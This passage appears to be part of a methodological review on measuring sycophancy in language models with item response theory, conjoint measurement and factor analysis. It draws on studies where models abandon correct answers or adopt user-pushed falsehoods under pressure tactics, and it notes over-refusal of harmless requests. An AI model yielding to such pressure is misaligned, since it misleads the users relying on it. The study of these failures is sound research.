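*Time-To-Inconsistency* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2025) tested nine language models on 700 questions, each followed by up to eight follow-ups, including appeals to emotion, expertise and consensus. The analysis kept only conversations that began with a correct answer and recorded when the first wrong one appeared, over 36,951 turns. One of the paper's statistical models, the Cox model, assumes that a given influence multiplies the risk of a first wrong answer by the same factor on every turn. The data violated this assumption for the most important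 influence, an abrupt change between one user message and the next.

Another type of equation, in which influences stretch or shrink the time to failure, predicted the later turns much better. Li and colleagues take this as evidence that it suits the process. But part of the advantage may be an artefact, because these equations used summaries of whole conversations, and a summary of how much a conversation drifted partly reveals how long it lasted.

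The sequential model also assumes that all conversations still in progress are alike, once resistance and difficulty are known. SPINE's scoring gives reason to doubt this, because its judge scores a language model's firmness on every turn and gives intermediate scores for partial concessions. A language model that has half conceded on turn 3 is probably more likely to collapse on turn 4 than one that has conceded nothing, but the sequential model counts both as having held. It also does not describe recoveries, so for benchmarks like SYCON-Bench, in which the conversation continues after a reversal, it covers only the time to the first reversal.

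### A term for the judge

The many-facet Rasch model, which the psychometrician John Michael Linacre introduced in 1989, adds a term for how strict each grader is. For a judge that labels each reply as holding or yielding, the equation is:

ln(P(judge records "hold") / P(judge records "yield")) = θ − b − severity

The log-odds of a judge crediting a reply with holding are one logit lower at a severity of 1 than at a severity of 0. The two graders that disagreed about the same SycEval answers would differ in severity by about one logit, as large as the gap between the stronger and weaker models in the earlier imaginary example.

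The same approach works for graded scores. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) models the step from each score on a five-point scale to the next, with a threshold for each step. A version for FIGS could use all four of its judge's ratings, so nobody would have to decide in advance which count as failures.

Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, used the many-facet model to study how nine language models rate hateful comments. More than 11,000 people had already rated a large set of comments, and their ratings provided estimates of how hateful each comment was and how hard each survey question was to endorse. Sachdeva and Boudol fixed those values, had the language models rate 70 of the comments, and estimated each model's severity as a rater. Sycophancy researchers could do the same with a reference set of replies that people have graded.

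Across a wider group of 33 language models, the more capable ones tended to be less likely to call a comment hateful (r = 0.52). If judges of sycophancy show a similar trend, replacing an old judge with a newer one would change every score on a benchmark, even if the tested models behaved the same.

A severity term requires judges to overlap, just as Bulut's analysis requires scaffolds to overlap. If one judge grades all of SycEval and another grades all of FIGS, a strict judge and a hard benchmark look the same in the data. Estimating severity also requires each judge's individual labels. *Talked Out of the Truth* had two judges label each response and added a third when they disagreed about any part of the label, which happened in about a fifth of cases. The majority vote makes the final labels more reliable, but those labels alone don't show how strict each judge was.

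The model's main assumption is that a judge is equally severe in every rating. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) notes that severity may vary with what the judge is rating and drift over a series of ratings, and develops versions that relax such assumptions. Sachdeva and Boudol found that their language models' ratings depended on the survey question, the order of the questions and the group that a comment targeted. High agreement didn't rule out problems, since the language models agreed well on whether comments called for violence but their use of the five response options didn't follow the intended order.

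The SycEval graders have a similar problem. The more lenient one penalised some correct answers only for their wording or format, which subtracting a constant can't correct.

### When a language model can be too stubborn

All the equations so far assume that a higher θ always improves the chance of success. This is reasonable when the user offers no sound evidence. But if the user is partly right, a very resistant language model will wrongly refuse to update. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, developed a response model for such cases. They call a tendency to behave in a certain way a propensity, and mention sycophancy as an example. Success on an item requires a propensity inside a band, with a lower limit l and an upper limit u:

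P(success) = A × σ(a′(θ − l)) × σ(a′(u − θ))

σ(x) is the logistic function, 1 / (1 + exp(−x)). The first σ falls towards zero when θ is too low, and the second does so when θ is too high. The remaining quantities depend on r, which is half the width of the band:

r = (u − l) / 2

a′ = a + exp(1/r) − 1

A = 1 / σ(a′r)²

A raises the peak of the curve to exactly 1 in the middle of the band, however narrow the band is. The adjusted discrimination a′ makes the curve steeper for narrow bands, which keeps the chance of success near 50% at both limits. (With a = 1, it is always between 50% and 57%.)

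The 2PL model is a limiting case. As u goes to infinity, the band becomes infinitely wide, so a′ approaches a, and A and the second σ both approach 1. This leaves σ(a(θ − l)), the 2PL model with difficulty l. The same framework therefore covers an ordinary pressure item, on which no amount of resistance is too much. An item on which the user is right is the opposite case, with an upper limit and no lower one.

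In a mixed case, a user makes one valid correction and one false claim. Suppose the band runs from −1 to 2 with a = 1. A language model with θ = 1 succeeds 95% of the time. One with θ = −2 gives in too easily and one with θ = 3 is too stubborn, so each succeeds 14% of the time. A 2PL model with difficulty −1 would predict 98% success for the language model with θ = 3.

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues tested four propensities:

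- a preference for red over blue
- risk aversion
- extraversion
- ultracrepidarianism, the habit of giving opinions on matters one knows nothing about.

Each propensity has a rubric with levels from −3 to +3, which GPT-4.1 used to assign a band of levels to each of 1,412 multiple-choice questions. One question offers a guaranteed $500, a guaranteed $400, or a 75.2% chance of $515. The guaranteed $500 is the best option, and the question's band runs from −1 to +3 because only a strong taste for risk would lead anyone to choose the gamble. Since the bands come from the rubric, this method can estimate θ for one language model without data from any others, whereas a 2PL model needs data from many language models to estimate its item difficulties.

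The researchers then used system prompts to push 12 language models towards each of the seven levels. The measured propensity mostly matched the prompted level, with a correlation of at least 0.9 in 37 of the 48 combinations of model and propensity, but there were clear exceptions, such as 0.12 for Nemotron on extraversion. The method also gave unreliable estimates when a model's answers put it beyond the end of the scale, such as −13.68 for o1, with a standard error of 393.

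### How well the bands predict new tasks

Adding the propensity bands modestly improved predictions on held-out tasks. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues trained a classifier to predict whether a language model would succeed on an item, first from ratings of the abilities the item demands and then with the propensity bands added. They measured accuracy by AUROC, the probability that the classifier ranks a random success above a random failure, where 0.5 is chance level. On 360 reading questions, half of them unanswerable from the passage, adding the ultracrepidarianism band raised AUROC by just under 0.02 on average.

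They repeated the comparison on six existing benchmarks, including the LSAT, a law school admissions test. For new questions from benchmarks the classifier had already seen, the gain was 0.0015, indistinguishable from zero. For a benchmark it had never seen, the gain was 0.019 and statistically significant, with improvements for 10 of the 12 language models. Replacing the band with its midpoint lowered AUROC on unseen benchmarks by about 0.008, so the band's width seems to carry some information.

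These tests provide more evidence about the items than about the language models. The classifier received each item's band rather than the θ estimated from the multiple-choice questions. It therefore remains uncertain how well a propensity measured on one set of questions predicts behaviour on another. A common scale for sycophancy would need such predictions to hold.

The two-sided model has a deeper difficulty with sycophancy because it can represent the ability to judge evidence only as a moderate level of stubbornness, somewhere inside both bands. A language model with this ability will hold its position when the user is wrong and update when the user is right. But a moderately stubborn language model that can't judge evidence might do well on the same items if the false claims are weak and the valid corrections are forceful. The two language models would score differently only on persuasive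 falsehoods and quietly stated truths. A benchmark that includes those items probably needs one trait for resisting pressure and another for responding to evidence.

### A battery without sycophancy

In October 2026, an overlapping team extended the approach to 28 propensities. In *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, Romero, Li and colleagues (2026) published a rubric and a question bank for each. The propensities include agreeableness and conformity, but not sycophancy. The conformity bank is the smallest, with 48 of the 8,376 questions.

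GPT-4o wrote each question to fit an intended band, and GPT-5.1 then assigned a band without seeing the intended one. The two bands matched exactly for 30.5% of the questions and were within one level at both ends for 83.2%. Agreement was worst for bands that stopped at 0, of which fewer than 9% matched exactly. The errors largely cancelled out, and the average centre of the bands moved by only 0.05 of a level. Still, one level is a lot on a seven-level scale, and both steps relied on the same rubrics. The agreement is therefore evidence that the procedure is fairly consistent, but not that the bands are correct. Romero and colleagues acknowledge that the bands have no ground truth, and they didn't estimate the propensity of any AI system.

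Every intended band in the battery also starts at −3 or ends at +3, so each question can detect an excess in only one direction, much like an ordinary 2PL item. A bank for sycophancy could begin the same way, with some questions on which the user is wrong and others on which the user is right. Testing the two-sided curve would also require questions on which the user is partly right, and actual responses from language models to check the bands against.

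## Whether kinds of pressure have a stable order of strength

The explanatory model gives each tactic one number for its strength, such as half a logit for a claim of expertise. Those numbers are useful only if the tactics keep the same order of strength across language models and questions.

### What a common order requires

Under the Rasch model, items can be compared regardless of which language models are tested, just as language models can be compared regardless of which items they face. When a language model faces the same question under two tactics, its resistance cancels out of the difference between its log odds of resisting each one. That difference should therefore be the same for every language model, apart from sampling error.

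In 1964, Duncan Luce and John Tukey published the theory of conjoint measurement, which sets out the conditions the data must meet for this to work. The theory applies when two factors, such as the language model and the tactic, jointly determine an outcome. Stanford AIMS Lab explains its two main conditions, which concern only the order of the outcomes, so a researcher can check them without first choosing an equation.

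Single cancellation requires models and tactics each to have one consistent order. If model A holds its position more often than model B under one tactic, it must do so under every tactic. Likewise, if a claim of expertise makes one model give way more often than a bare objection does, it must do so for every model.

Double cancellation concerns the size of the gaps. Suppose three imaginary models have these chances of holding on the same question:

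| | Bare objection | Claim of expertise | Fabricated citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 95% | 85% | 60% |
| Model B | 80% | 70% | 55% |
| Model C | 65% | 50% | 40% |

The table satisfies single cancellation, because model A holds more often than B and B more often than C against every tactic, and the tactics get harder from left to right in every row. A holds more often against a claim of expertise (85%) than B does against a bare objection (80%), so A's lead over B is larger than the difference between those two tactics. B holds more often against a citation (55%) than C does against a claim of expertise (50%), so B's lead over C is larger than the difference between those two. If these leads and differences are fixed amounts, they add up, so A's lead over C must be larger than the whole difference between a bare objection and a citation. A should then hold more often against a citation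 than C does against a bare objection, but it holds less often (60% against 65%).

No set of fixed strengths can produce this table, regardless of the curve used to convert them into probabilities. A researcher could still rank the three tactics, but could not say how many logits apart they are.

The 2PL model is less demanding, but it doesn't guarantee the spacing of items or their order. Language models keep the same order on every item, but the order of items can differ between language models. Suppose one item has b = 0 and a = 2, and another has b = −0.5 and a = 0.5. A language model with θ = 1 holds 88% of the time on the first and 68% on the second. With θ = −1, the figures are 12% and 44%, which reverses the order of the items. This matters because discrimination varied roughly tenfold in the safety benchmarks that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues analysed. The tactics applied to a question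 would keep their order if they all had the same discrimination, but someone would have to check that.

### Testing the conditions by repeated sampling

People remember exam questions, so they can't answer the same one a hundred times afresh. Testers see only one right or wrong answer, not the probability behind it, so in human testing they have had to assume that the cancellation conditions hold. A language model can start each conversation with no memory of the last, so a researcher can sample many independent replies to the same item at a temperature above zero and estimate the probability.

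To separate the 60% and 65% in the imaginary table by two standard errors, a researcher would need about 750 replies in each of the two cells. A proper test also has to allow for sampling error in every cell at once, since some comparisons will come out in the wrong order by chance.

Another approach is to estimate the shape of the curve from the data. The Rasch model assumes that the probability of a response depends only on the difference θ − b, and that the logistic function converts this difference into a probability. When the model fits badly, either assumption may be wrong. The Stanford chapter keeps the first assumption but replaces the logistic function with any curve that never falls. If this flexible curve fits well, only the logistic shape was wrong, and the language models and items can still be placed on a common scale. If it still fits badly, the language models and items interact.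 The cause may be a few faulty items, such as ones with a wrong answer key, or the items may measure more than one trait.

Deleting enough items will make almost any data look additive, so the chapter counts a pass only if each deletion had a principled reason. There appears to be no published cancellation test of language models under pressure. The available studies compare average yield rates, which can reveal large reversals but combine results from many questions.

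### The question matters more than the tactic

*Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2026) compared the influence of the question, the language model and the kind of pressure in one experiment. Its team is different from the one that reran SycEval on small open models. They tested eight language models with reasoning switched off, then retested two of them, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, at maximum reasoning. Each model got the same 200 questions under 13 kinds of pressure in four-turn conversations, which produced 103,939 graded replies in total.

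The first turn contains only the question. In the other three, the user pushes a particular answer in fixed words, starting with a doubt such as "Are you sure it isn't X?" In the plain repetition condition, the user writes nothing else. The other 12 conditions add a sentence before those words. This sentence is a logical fallacy, such as an appeal to popularity, in eight conditions and expresses an emotion in four.

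Two language models judged every reply, and the main analysis uses only the replies they agreed on. The outcome is adoption, meaning the last reply endorses the pushed answer but the first reply did not. A model that starts with a different wrong answer can therefore also count as adopting.

Yang and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to 18,631 conversations with reasoning switched off and measured its success by McFadden's R²:

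R² = 1 − ln L(fitted) / ln L(constant)

L(fitted) is the probability the regression gives to the outcomes that occurred. L(constant) is the probability they get from an equation that gives every conversation the same chance of adoption. R² is 0 if the regression does no better than the constant equation and approaches 1 as its predictions become certain and correct.

The full regression reached 0.523. Leaving out the type of question lowered this by 0.485, leaving out the language model by 0.139, and leaving out the tactic by 0.009. These losses add up to more than 0.523 because each includes the factor's interactions with the other two. The losses ranked in the same order with either judge alone.

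The types of question differ in how hard the pushed answer is to check and in whether training discourages the model from agreeing:

| Type of question | Example of a pushed answer | Adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Well-known fact | Water boils at 110 °C | 1.3% |
| Logic puzzle, one clue refutes the answer | A Swede's house is red | 6.4% |
| Logic puzzle, 4 to 16 clues needed ("deep") | A Dane owns the dog | 29.7% |
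| Quantity nobody has established | A galaxy has exactly 49 billion stars | 8.0% |
| Contested policy | Abortion should nearly always be legal | 13.1% |
| Personal choice | A warm bath is better than a slow walk tonight | 77.0% |

The puzzles are the best evidence that adoption depends on how hard the pushed answer is to check. They come in pairs that share the same clues and differ only in the final question. A constraint solver, a program that searches for contradictions, found the fewest clues needed to rule out each pushed answer. Every model adopted the pushed answer more often on the question that took more clues, by 7.3 to 43.1 percentage points. Pooled adoption reached 48.0% when ruling out the answer took 12 or 16 clues.

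Systems of linear equations, by contrast, are laborious to solve, but one substitution is enough to show that a solution is wrong. Their pooled adoption rate was about 6%, close to that of the easy puzzles.

The 0.485 figure depends on which questions the researchers chose. When a benchmark's questions range from the capital of France to whether to have a bath, the choice of question will have a lot of influence. About 1,300 of the 2,453 adoptions involve personal choices, which have no sound answer to abandon and so would not count as pressure items in the sense used here. With a narrower set of questions, the question would probably account for a smaller share and the tactic for a larger one.

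Even the order of the question types changes between models. DeepSeek V4 Flash endorsed the user's view on contested policy in 51.4% of conversations and accepted invented quantities in 24.6%. For Gemini 3 Flash, the figures were 2.3% and 35.6%. This looks like a failure of single cancellation, and one difficulty per question type could not describe both models.

### Flipping and deference

Yang and colleagues also separated two behaviours that a yield rate combines: flips, where the model yields on a question it can reliably answer without pressure, and deference, where it yields on a question it can't. To classify each conversation, they looked at the model's first answers to the same question in the other 12 conditions. They counted the question as one the model could answer if at least 80% of those answers were correct, and as one it couldn't if at most 20% were. They excluded cases in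 between.

On deep puzzles, models yielded in 3.5% of conversations about questions they could solve and in 35.5% of those about questions they couldn't. For Claude Sonnet 5, the counts were 1 of 80 and 13 of 24. Most of the yielding on these puzzles therefore came from models following a confident user on a problem they had not solved, rather than abandoning an answer they could work out themselves.

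This weakens the common rule of counting only the questions that a model first answered correctly. When models happened to answer correctly a deep puzzle they usually got wrong, they adopted the answer they were pushed toward 38.6% of the time, compared with 34.7% when their first answer was wrong. A lucky guess did not visibly reduce deference, so a benchmark that checks the answer only once will record some deference as flipping.

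With maximum reasoning, adoption on deep puzzles fell to zero for both models tested, from 19.2% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 12.5% for GPT-5.6 Luna. Before any pressure, Luna solved 24.4% of these puzzles with reasoning off and 98.1% with reasoning at maximum. Claude's improvement is harder to measure because many of its replies to the largest puzzles ran out of space and produced no result. In the conversations available in both settings, its adoption fell by 7.8 points.

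Reasoning had less effect on items without a checkable answer. Claude's endorsement of personal choices fell from 44.2% to 25.2%, while Luna's fell only from 91.0% to 89.6%. An item's difficulty can thus disappear when a model has more time to reason, even if the user's messages stay the same.

### Thirteen ways to push the same answer

Plain repetition worked at least as well as the more elaborate tactics. It led to adoption in 15.0% of conversations, compared with 12.9% for fallacies and 13.2% for emotional messages. When Yang and colleagues compared conditions within the same model and question, fallacies lowered adoption by 3.6 points and emotional messages by 3.2.

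These averages hide differences between individual tactics. The regression grouped the 13 conditions into three classes (plain, fallacy and emotion), so its figure of 0.009 doesn't measure variation within a class. Among the fallacies, adoption was 17.4% when the user claimed that everyone else agreed, 16.5% when the user had already acted on the answer for months, and 15.9% when the user claimed expertise. It was only 9.1% when the user insisted that the model either agreed or didn't care about helping. Perhaps training has taught models to resist such obvious manipulation.

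The gap between 17.4% and 9.1% is about 0.75 logits. The gap on any one question is probably larger, since averaging over easy and hard questions shrinks differences in logits. But the gap between well-known facts and personal choices, calculated the same way, is about 5.5 logits.

The strengths of combined tactics may not add up either. Combining the claim of expertise with the ultimatum led to adoption in 11.7% of conversations, less than the claim of expertise alone. SycEval's cumulative levels need the same check, since an added element may not make an objection stronger.

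### Studies in which the tactic matters more

Tactics had larger effects in *Talked Out of the Truth*, the study of questions about images. It used five short messages that assert the same wrong answer as a bare statement, a belief, a firm conviction, an expert's judgement or the consensus of other people. These are the yield rates when the message came in the same turn as the question:

| | Statement | Authority | Consensus | Belief | Conviction |
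|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 78.9% | 51.0% | 39.0% | 30.3% | 17.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60.4% | 52.3% | 37.5% | 35.8% | 14.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 30.8% | 17.5% | 14.6% | 12.3% | 9.7% |
| Grok 4.2 | 52.7% | 39.3% | 39.0% | 28.7% | 24.7% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 66.8% | 65.4% | 68.7% | 43.9% | 53.3% |

The tactics fall in exactly the same order for four of the five models, which is encouraging for a common scale, but the spacing between them differs. The gap between the bare statement and the firm conviction is 2.8 logits for GPT-5.4 Mini, 2.2 for Claude, 1.4 for Gemini and 1.2 for Grok. The Rasch model predicts roughly equal gaps, and these differences are too large to be due to chance alone. GPT-5.4 Mini also yielded somewhat less often than Grok to a firm conviction but far more often to a bare statement. This is a rough check and not a proper cancellation test, because each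 rate averages over many questions and the questions differ slightly between models.

The order is less stable when the timing changes. In the study's multi-turn setting, the model answers first and then receives the same message once. In the single-turn setting, the odds of sycophantic reasoning were 1.47 times as high under authority as under consensus. In the multi-turn setting they were 0.49 times as high, so consensus was stronger.

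The reversal did not occur in every model. Claude's yield rate for authority fell from 52.3% to 42.8%, while its rate for consensus rose from 37.5% to 56.1%. Grok's rates fell to 1.0% for authority and 14.5% for consensus. GPT-5.4 Mini and Gemini yielded slightly more often to authority than to consensus in both settings, and Mistral yielded more often to consensus in both. Giving each tactic a single strength, or even a separate strength for each setting, would misdescribe some of these models.

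Small changes in wording also affect the yield rate. The researchers wrote three paraphrases of each message and reran the single-turn test on a subset of questions. "Everyone I have consulted agrees" led to a yield rate of 43.1%, while "Everyone else I've asked says" led to 25.5%. If a benchmark uses only one wording per tactic, the effect of the tactic can't be separated from the effect of the wording. The statement and authority tactics remained the strongest on average, but the order of the weaker ones was only partly clear.

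Some of the yielding in this study may be reasonable deference to experts. The pathology questions, which had the highest rates of yielding, have yes-or-no answers, and the models answered between 53% and 66% of them correctly without pressure. If a model guesses whenever it doesn't know, at least half of its correct answers at that accuracy are lucky guesses. It is then reasonable for the model to follow an expert's opinion, so the measured strength of the authority tactic partly reflects the opinion's value as evidence.

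Huang, Fu and Ren (2026), in *SyPS*, tested how nine open-weight models respond to social cues in a single turn. They took three sets of prompts from ELEPHANT and wrote each prompt in eight versions, one neutral and seven with a cue such as confidence, distress or a request for validation. Their main score is the share of pairs of versions of the same item that receive different labels. If one version out of eight differs from the rest, the score is 0.25. Llama 3.2 3B scored 0.234 on a set of statements containing unsupported assumptions, so its judgement was far from stable. But the score doesn't measure direction, so two models that respond to opposite cues can get the same result.

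The effects of individual cues are more useful for ordering tactics. On a subset of those statements, a plea for reassurance raised the rate of agreement by 22.4 percentage points over the neutral version. On Reddit posts where the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong, it raised the rate at which models sided with the poster by 15.3 points. Expressions of distress lowered agreement with the statements by 0.8 points and raised the rate of siding with the poster by 5.2 points. Paraphrases gave similar results, except that the tiny effect of distress on agreement with the statements changed sign.

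Asking for validation put more pressure on the model than expressing distress did on both sets, but the gap was about twice as large on one set as on the other. Huang and colleagues advise against reading scores from different datasets as positions on one scale. Neither set has a factual answer key, so a model that changed its label didn't necessarily give up a sound judgement.

*Pressure, What Pressure?* provides the clearest case of graded pressure. It varies the user's claimed status from student to specialist to Nobel laureate. As the status rose, the rate at which Llama 3.1 8B kept its stance fell from 98.1% to 96.9% to 95.3% on factual questions, and from 94.4% to 92.1% to 88.7% on opinion questions.

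From the lowest level to the highest, the drop is 2.8 points on factual questions and 5.7 points on opinions, or about 0.9 and 0.8 in logits. A common scale would predict this similarity, since the same increase in pressure should have a similar effect in logits on easy and hard questions. However, the test used only 119 groups of questions, so the factual figures correspond to roughly two, four and six changed answers. The order of the levels is more credible than the spacing between them, because two further-trained versions of the same model showed the same order on both types of question.

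It is unclear what the levels measure, because status, certainty and the closing question all change together. The student asks what the model thinks, whereas the laureate claims absolute certainty and ends with "Surely you agree?" The experiment therefore ranks three whole messages and does not isolate the effect of authority. The published breakdown by level also covers only one base model and its further-trained versions.

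### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement arises because the studies compare tactics with different baselines. SyPS compares each cue with a neutral prompt, so the cue's measured effect includes the effect of applying any pressure at all. Yang and colleagues compare each fallacy with plain repetition, in which the user already insists on an answer three times. Their result means that a fallacy adds little to insistence, but insistence itself could still have a large effect. Indeed, 84.0% of the final adoptions first appeared right after the first push.

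The image study matches them on one point: its bare statement was the strongest message for four of the five models, and adding the user's conviction weakened it. The model may treat a sentence such as "The answer is 12" as information supplied with the question, whereas "I am convinced" marks the answer as an opinion.

The choice of outcome also matters. Yang and colleagues count only what the model endorses at the end, so they miss concessions that models sometimes make and then withdraw. On deep puzzles without reasoning, GPT-5.6 Luna endorsed the pushed answer in 12.5% of last replies but at some point in 59.8% of conversations. On questions with an answer key, most withdrawals did not restore the correct answer. When the researchers counted endorsement on any turn, leaving out the tactic lowered R² by 0.015 instead of 0.009, which is still small. *Pressure, What Pressure?* instead records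 whether a reply contradicts the model's unpressured answer, so it can register a change even if the model doesn't adopt the user's view.

A tactic can make little difference on questions where models almost never or almost always yield. About a third of the conversations in the regression concern well-known facts, on which models almost never yielded under any condition. Gemini 3 Flash, by contrast, endorsed 99.5% of the personal choices it was pushed to endorse. The image study kept only questions that a model had first answered correctly, and most of its yield rates fall in the middle, where differences between tactics are easier to see.

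The two studies that measured the question, the model and the tactic together both found that the question matters most, then the model, then the tactic. In the paraphrase test on images, the standard deviation was 2.26 logits between questions, 1.43 between models, 0.94 between tactics and 0.45 between wordings of the same tactic. Tactics therefore account for about 11% of the combined variance of these four, and questions for 62%. The studies differ on whether tactics matter a little or hardly at all.

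### What a fitted difficulty would capture

On this evidence, a difficulty fitted to existing pressure items would mostly reflect the question rather than the pressure tactic. It would measure how hard the user's claim is for current models to check or, if the claim can't be checked, how firmly their training discourages agreement. The tactic would have a smaller effect, which would depend on the timing, the wording and the model. Two benchmarks with different tactics but similar questions could therefore have similar difficulties, and the same tactic could look mild on one set of questions and severe on another.

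A scale that measures pressure itself needs data in which differences between questions can't explain most of the results. Researchers would have to test every language model with every tactic on the same questions, using several wordings of each tactic and varying the order of tactics across turns. They would also need a neutral follow-up message to separate the effect of pressure from the effect of asking again. Sampling each model's answers repeatedly without pressure would show which questions it can reliably answer, and doing the same under pressure would provide the cell probabilities for a cancellation test. Yang and colleagues ran each combination of model, question and tactic only once, so their data can't provide those probabilities.

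Tactics are hard to rank because flips are rare on questions that models reliably solve. The deep-puzzle data contain 11 flips in 310 conversations across all 13 conditions. To tell apart two tactics that cause flips 5% and 3% of the time, with a gap of two standard errors, a researcher would need about 770 conversations per tactic, and more if the conversations share questions. Questions that models can answer correctly but often flip on would need far fewer conversations, but they may be hard to find, because models mostly kept the answers they could verify.

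## Whether resistance to pressure is one trait or several

The Rasch and 2PL models assume that a single value, θ, is enough to describe each language model's resistance to pressure. Psychometricians call a set of items one-dimensional if two language models with the same θ have the same chance of resisting on every item, whatever kind of pressure the item applies. No real test meets this condition exactly, so researchers ask whether the departures are large enough to matter.

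### Two traits and no single order

When one trait isn't enough, multidimensional item response theory gives each language model several. With two traits, the formula is:

P(hold) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + d)))

θ₁ and θ₂ are the language model's positions on the two traits, and a₁ and a₂ are how strongly the item depends on each. The constant d does the work of difficulty with the opposite sign, so a higher d means an easier item. If a₂ is zero and d = −a₁b, the formula reduces to the 2PL model.

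Suppose that θ₁ is resistance to a bare dispute ("I don't think that's right") and θ₂ is resistance to a confidently asserted wrong answer. Model A has θ₁ = 1.5 and θ₂ = 0, model B has θ₁ = 0.5 and θ₂ = 1, and d is 0 for every item:

| | Model A holds | Model B holds |
|---|---|---|
| Bare dispute (a₁ = 1, a₂ = 0) | 82% | 62% |
| Asserted wrong answer (a₁ = 0, a₂ = 1) | 50% | 73% |
| Equal mixture (a₁ = 0.5, a₂ = 0.5) | 68% | 68% |

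If three quarters of a benchmark's items are disputes and the rest are assertions, model A holds 74% of the time and model B holds 65%. With the proportions reversed, A holds 58% of the time and B holds 70%. Neither result is a mistake, because which model is more resistant depends on how much weight someone chooses to give each kind of pressure. If a researcher fits a single θ anyway, the second trait may show up as differential item functioning, in which an item is harder for one group of language models than for another group with equal resistance.

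The formula also lets strength on one trait make up for weakness on the other, which is a doubtful assumption for some messages. A language model that always gives in to flattery may give in to flattery plus a fabricated citation, even if it resists fabricated citations well on their own. Other versions of the formula handle this by calculating a separate probability for each trait and multiplying them.

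### How to count traits

Factor analysis starts from the correlations between several tests across many language models. If a single factor explains these correlations, each test has a loading, which is its correlation with that factor. The correlation between any two tests is then the product of their loadings. For example, loadings of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 produce correlations of 0.72, 0.45 and 0.40. If the observed correlations differ from these products by more than chance would explain, one factor is not enough to account for them.

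If one factor explains the correlations among three tests, the product of the three correlations equals the square of the product of the loadings, so it can't be negative. Two tests can correlate negatively and still measure one trait, as long as one of them measures it in reverse. But if one of the three correlations is negative and the other two are positive, one factor can't reproduce them.

Researchers often use parallel analysis, which John Horn introduced in 1965, to decide how many factors to keep. They generate many random datasets of the same size as the real one and keep a factor only if it accounts for more variance than the factor of the same rank usually does in random data. They also use fit indices such as the root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA), which measures how badly the factors reproduce the observed correlations. An RMSEA below 0.06 conventionally counts as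 a close fit. The comparative fit index (CFI) measures the improvement over assuming that the tests are unrelated, and the usual minimum is 0.95.

Researchers can also fit item response models with one, two, three or more traits directly to the ones and zeros. Adding a trait always improves the fit to the data used for estimation, so a fair comparison needs a penalty for complexity, such as the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), or a test on language models left out of the fitting.

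### Eight safety benchmarks

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues have done all of this for safety benchmarks. Their suite contains 5,255 items from eight benchmarks. HarmBench, SORRY-Bench, AdvBench, Do-Not-Answer and AHB test whether a language model refuses harmful requests. OR-Bench-Hard tests whether it answers harmless requests that look harmful. Health-ORSC covers requests whose harm depends on the context, and TruthfulQA tests whether it repeats common falsehoods. They collected one reply per item at temperature zero and scored it with its benchmark's prescribed method. The factor analysis uses the 134 of 192 language models with a valid score on every retained item.

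The factor analysis used the correlations between the ability estimates from the eight separate 2PL models. One factor explained 47% of the variance and fitted badly, with an RMSEA of 0.32. Two factors explained 69%, with a CFI of 0.88. Three explained 77%, with a CFI of 0.97, though no solution fitted closely by RMSEA.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues call the three factors refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench correlate at 0.89, and both correlate negatively with OR-Bench-Hard, at −0.67 to −0.77. Language models that refuse harmful requests more often thus also tend to refuse harmless ones more often, so the three benchmarks measure one trait, with OR-Bench-Hard scored in the opposite direction. The correlation of only 0.01 between truthfulness and refusal strictness is evidence for a second trait.

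The third factor is less certain. One version of parallel analysis kept three factors and another kept two. Fitting multidimensional models directly to the items gave similarly mixed results. Adding a second trait improved the log-likelihood for held-out language models by 14,718, a third by 6,794 and a fourth by 2,286, but BIC was best with two traits. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues conclude that there are at least two traits and use the third as additional description.

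The scoring methods are another reason for caution about that third factor. It rests on AdvBench and Health-ORSC, which correlate at 0.58 and are the only benchmarks in the suite scored by string matching, a search for set phrases in the reply. AdvBench consists of harmful requests, so its content would seem to place it with HarmBench. Its correlation with Health-ORSC may partly reflect how a language model words its refusals.

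The results show that benchmarks with the same label can measure unrelated things, and that 134 language models are enough to detect this. They don't show how many traits underlie resistance to pressure, because none of the eight benchmarks tests sycophancy.

### Sycophancy tests that barely correlate

Syco-bench is one of the few sycophancy benchmarks built from several distinct tests. Its four tests measure whether a language model sides with the user against a friend, shifts its position towards the user's, favours an idea because the user proposed it, and plays along with delusions. According to the benchmark's website, the relationships between the tests are "generally weak". Çelebi and colleagues report correlations below 0.3 in their summary of Syco-bench. According to the website, each test may capture a fairly independent aspect of sycophancy, or some of the tests may not measure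 sycophancy well.

Unreliable scores could also produce weak correlations. Charles Spearman, who invented factor analysis, showed in 1904 how measurement error shrinks them:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of test 1 × reliability of test 2)

A low correlation between two tests is hard to interpret without knowing each test's reliability, which is the share of the variance in its scores that isn't measurement error. An observed correlation of 0.3 corresponds to a true correlation of 0.6 if both tests have a reliability of 0.5, but only 0.33 if both have a reliability of 0.9.

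Even a perfectly reliable sycophancy test can measure something other than sycophancy. *Not Your Typical Sycophant* (2026) argues that apparent sycophancy may result from other biases that coincide with it or hide it. It instead presents a factual question as a bet between two people, such as the user and a friend, so that both answers appear in the same prompt. Scores on two ordinary benchmarks that trigger different biases could correlate weakly even if deference to the user were a single trait.

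### A correlation table that doesn't match its data

Different kinds of pressure within one benchmark should be easier to compare, since the questions and scoring stay the same. Guo, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking and Mitigate Psychological Sycophancy in Medical Vision-Language Models*, tested 16 models that answer questions about medical images. After a correct answer, the user applied one of seven kinds of pressure and asked the model to reconsider. The published correlations between the seven yield rates range from −0.51 to 0.80. The highest is between warnings about serious consequences and doubts about the image quality, and the lowest is between pointing to a particular wrong option ("mimicry") and citing a senior consultant ("authority").

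Taken at face value, these correlations rule out a single factor. Expert correction correlates positively with both authority (0.64) and mimicry (0.15), but authority and mimicry correlate negatively with each other. A single factor can't produce three correlations whose product is negative.

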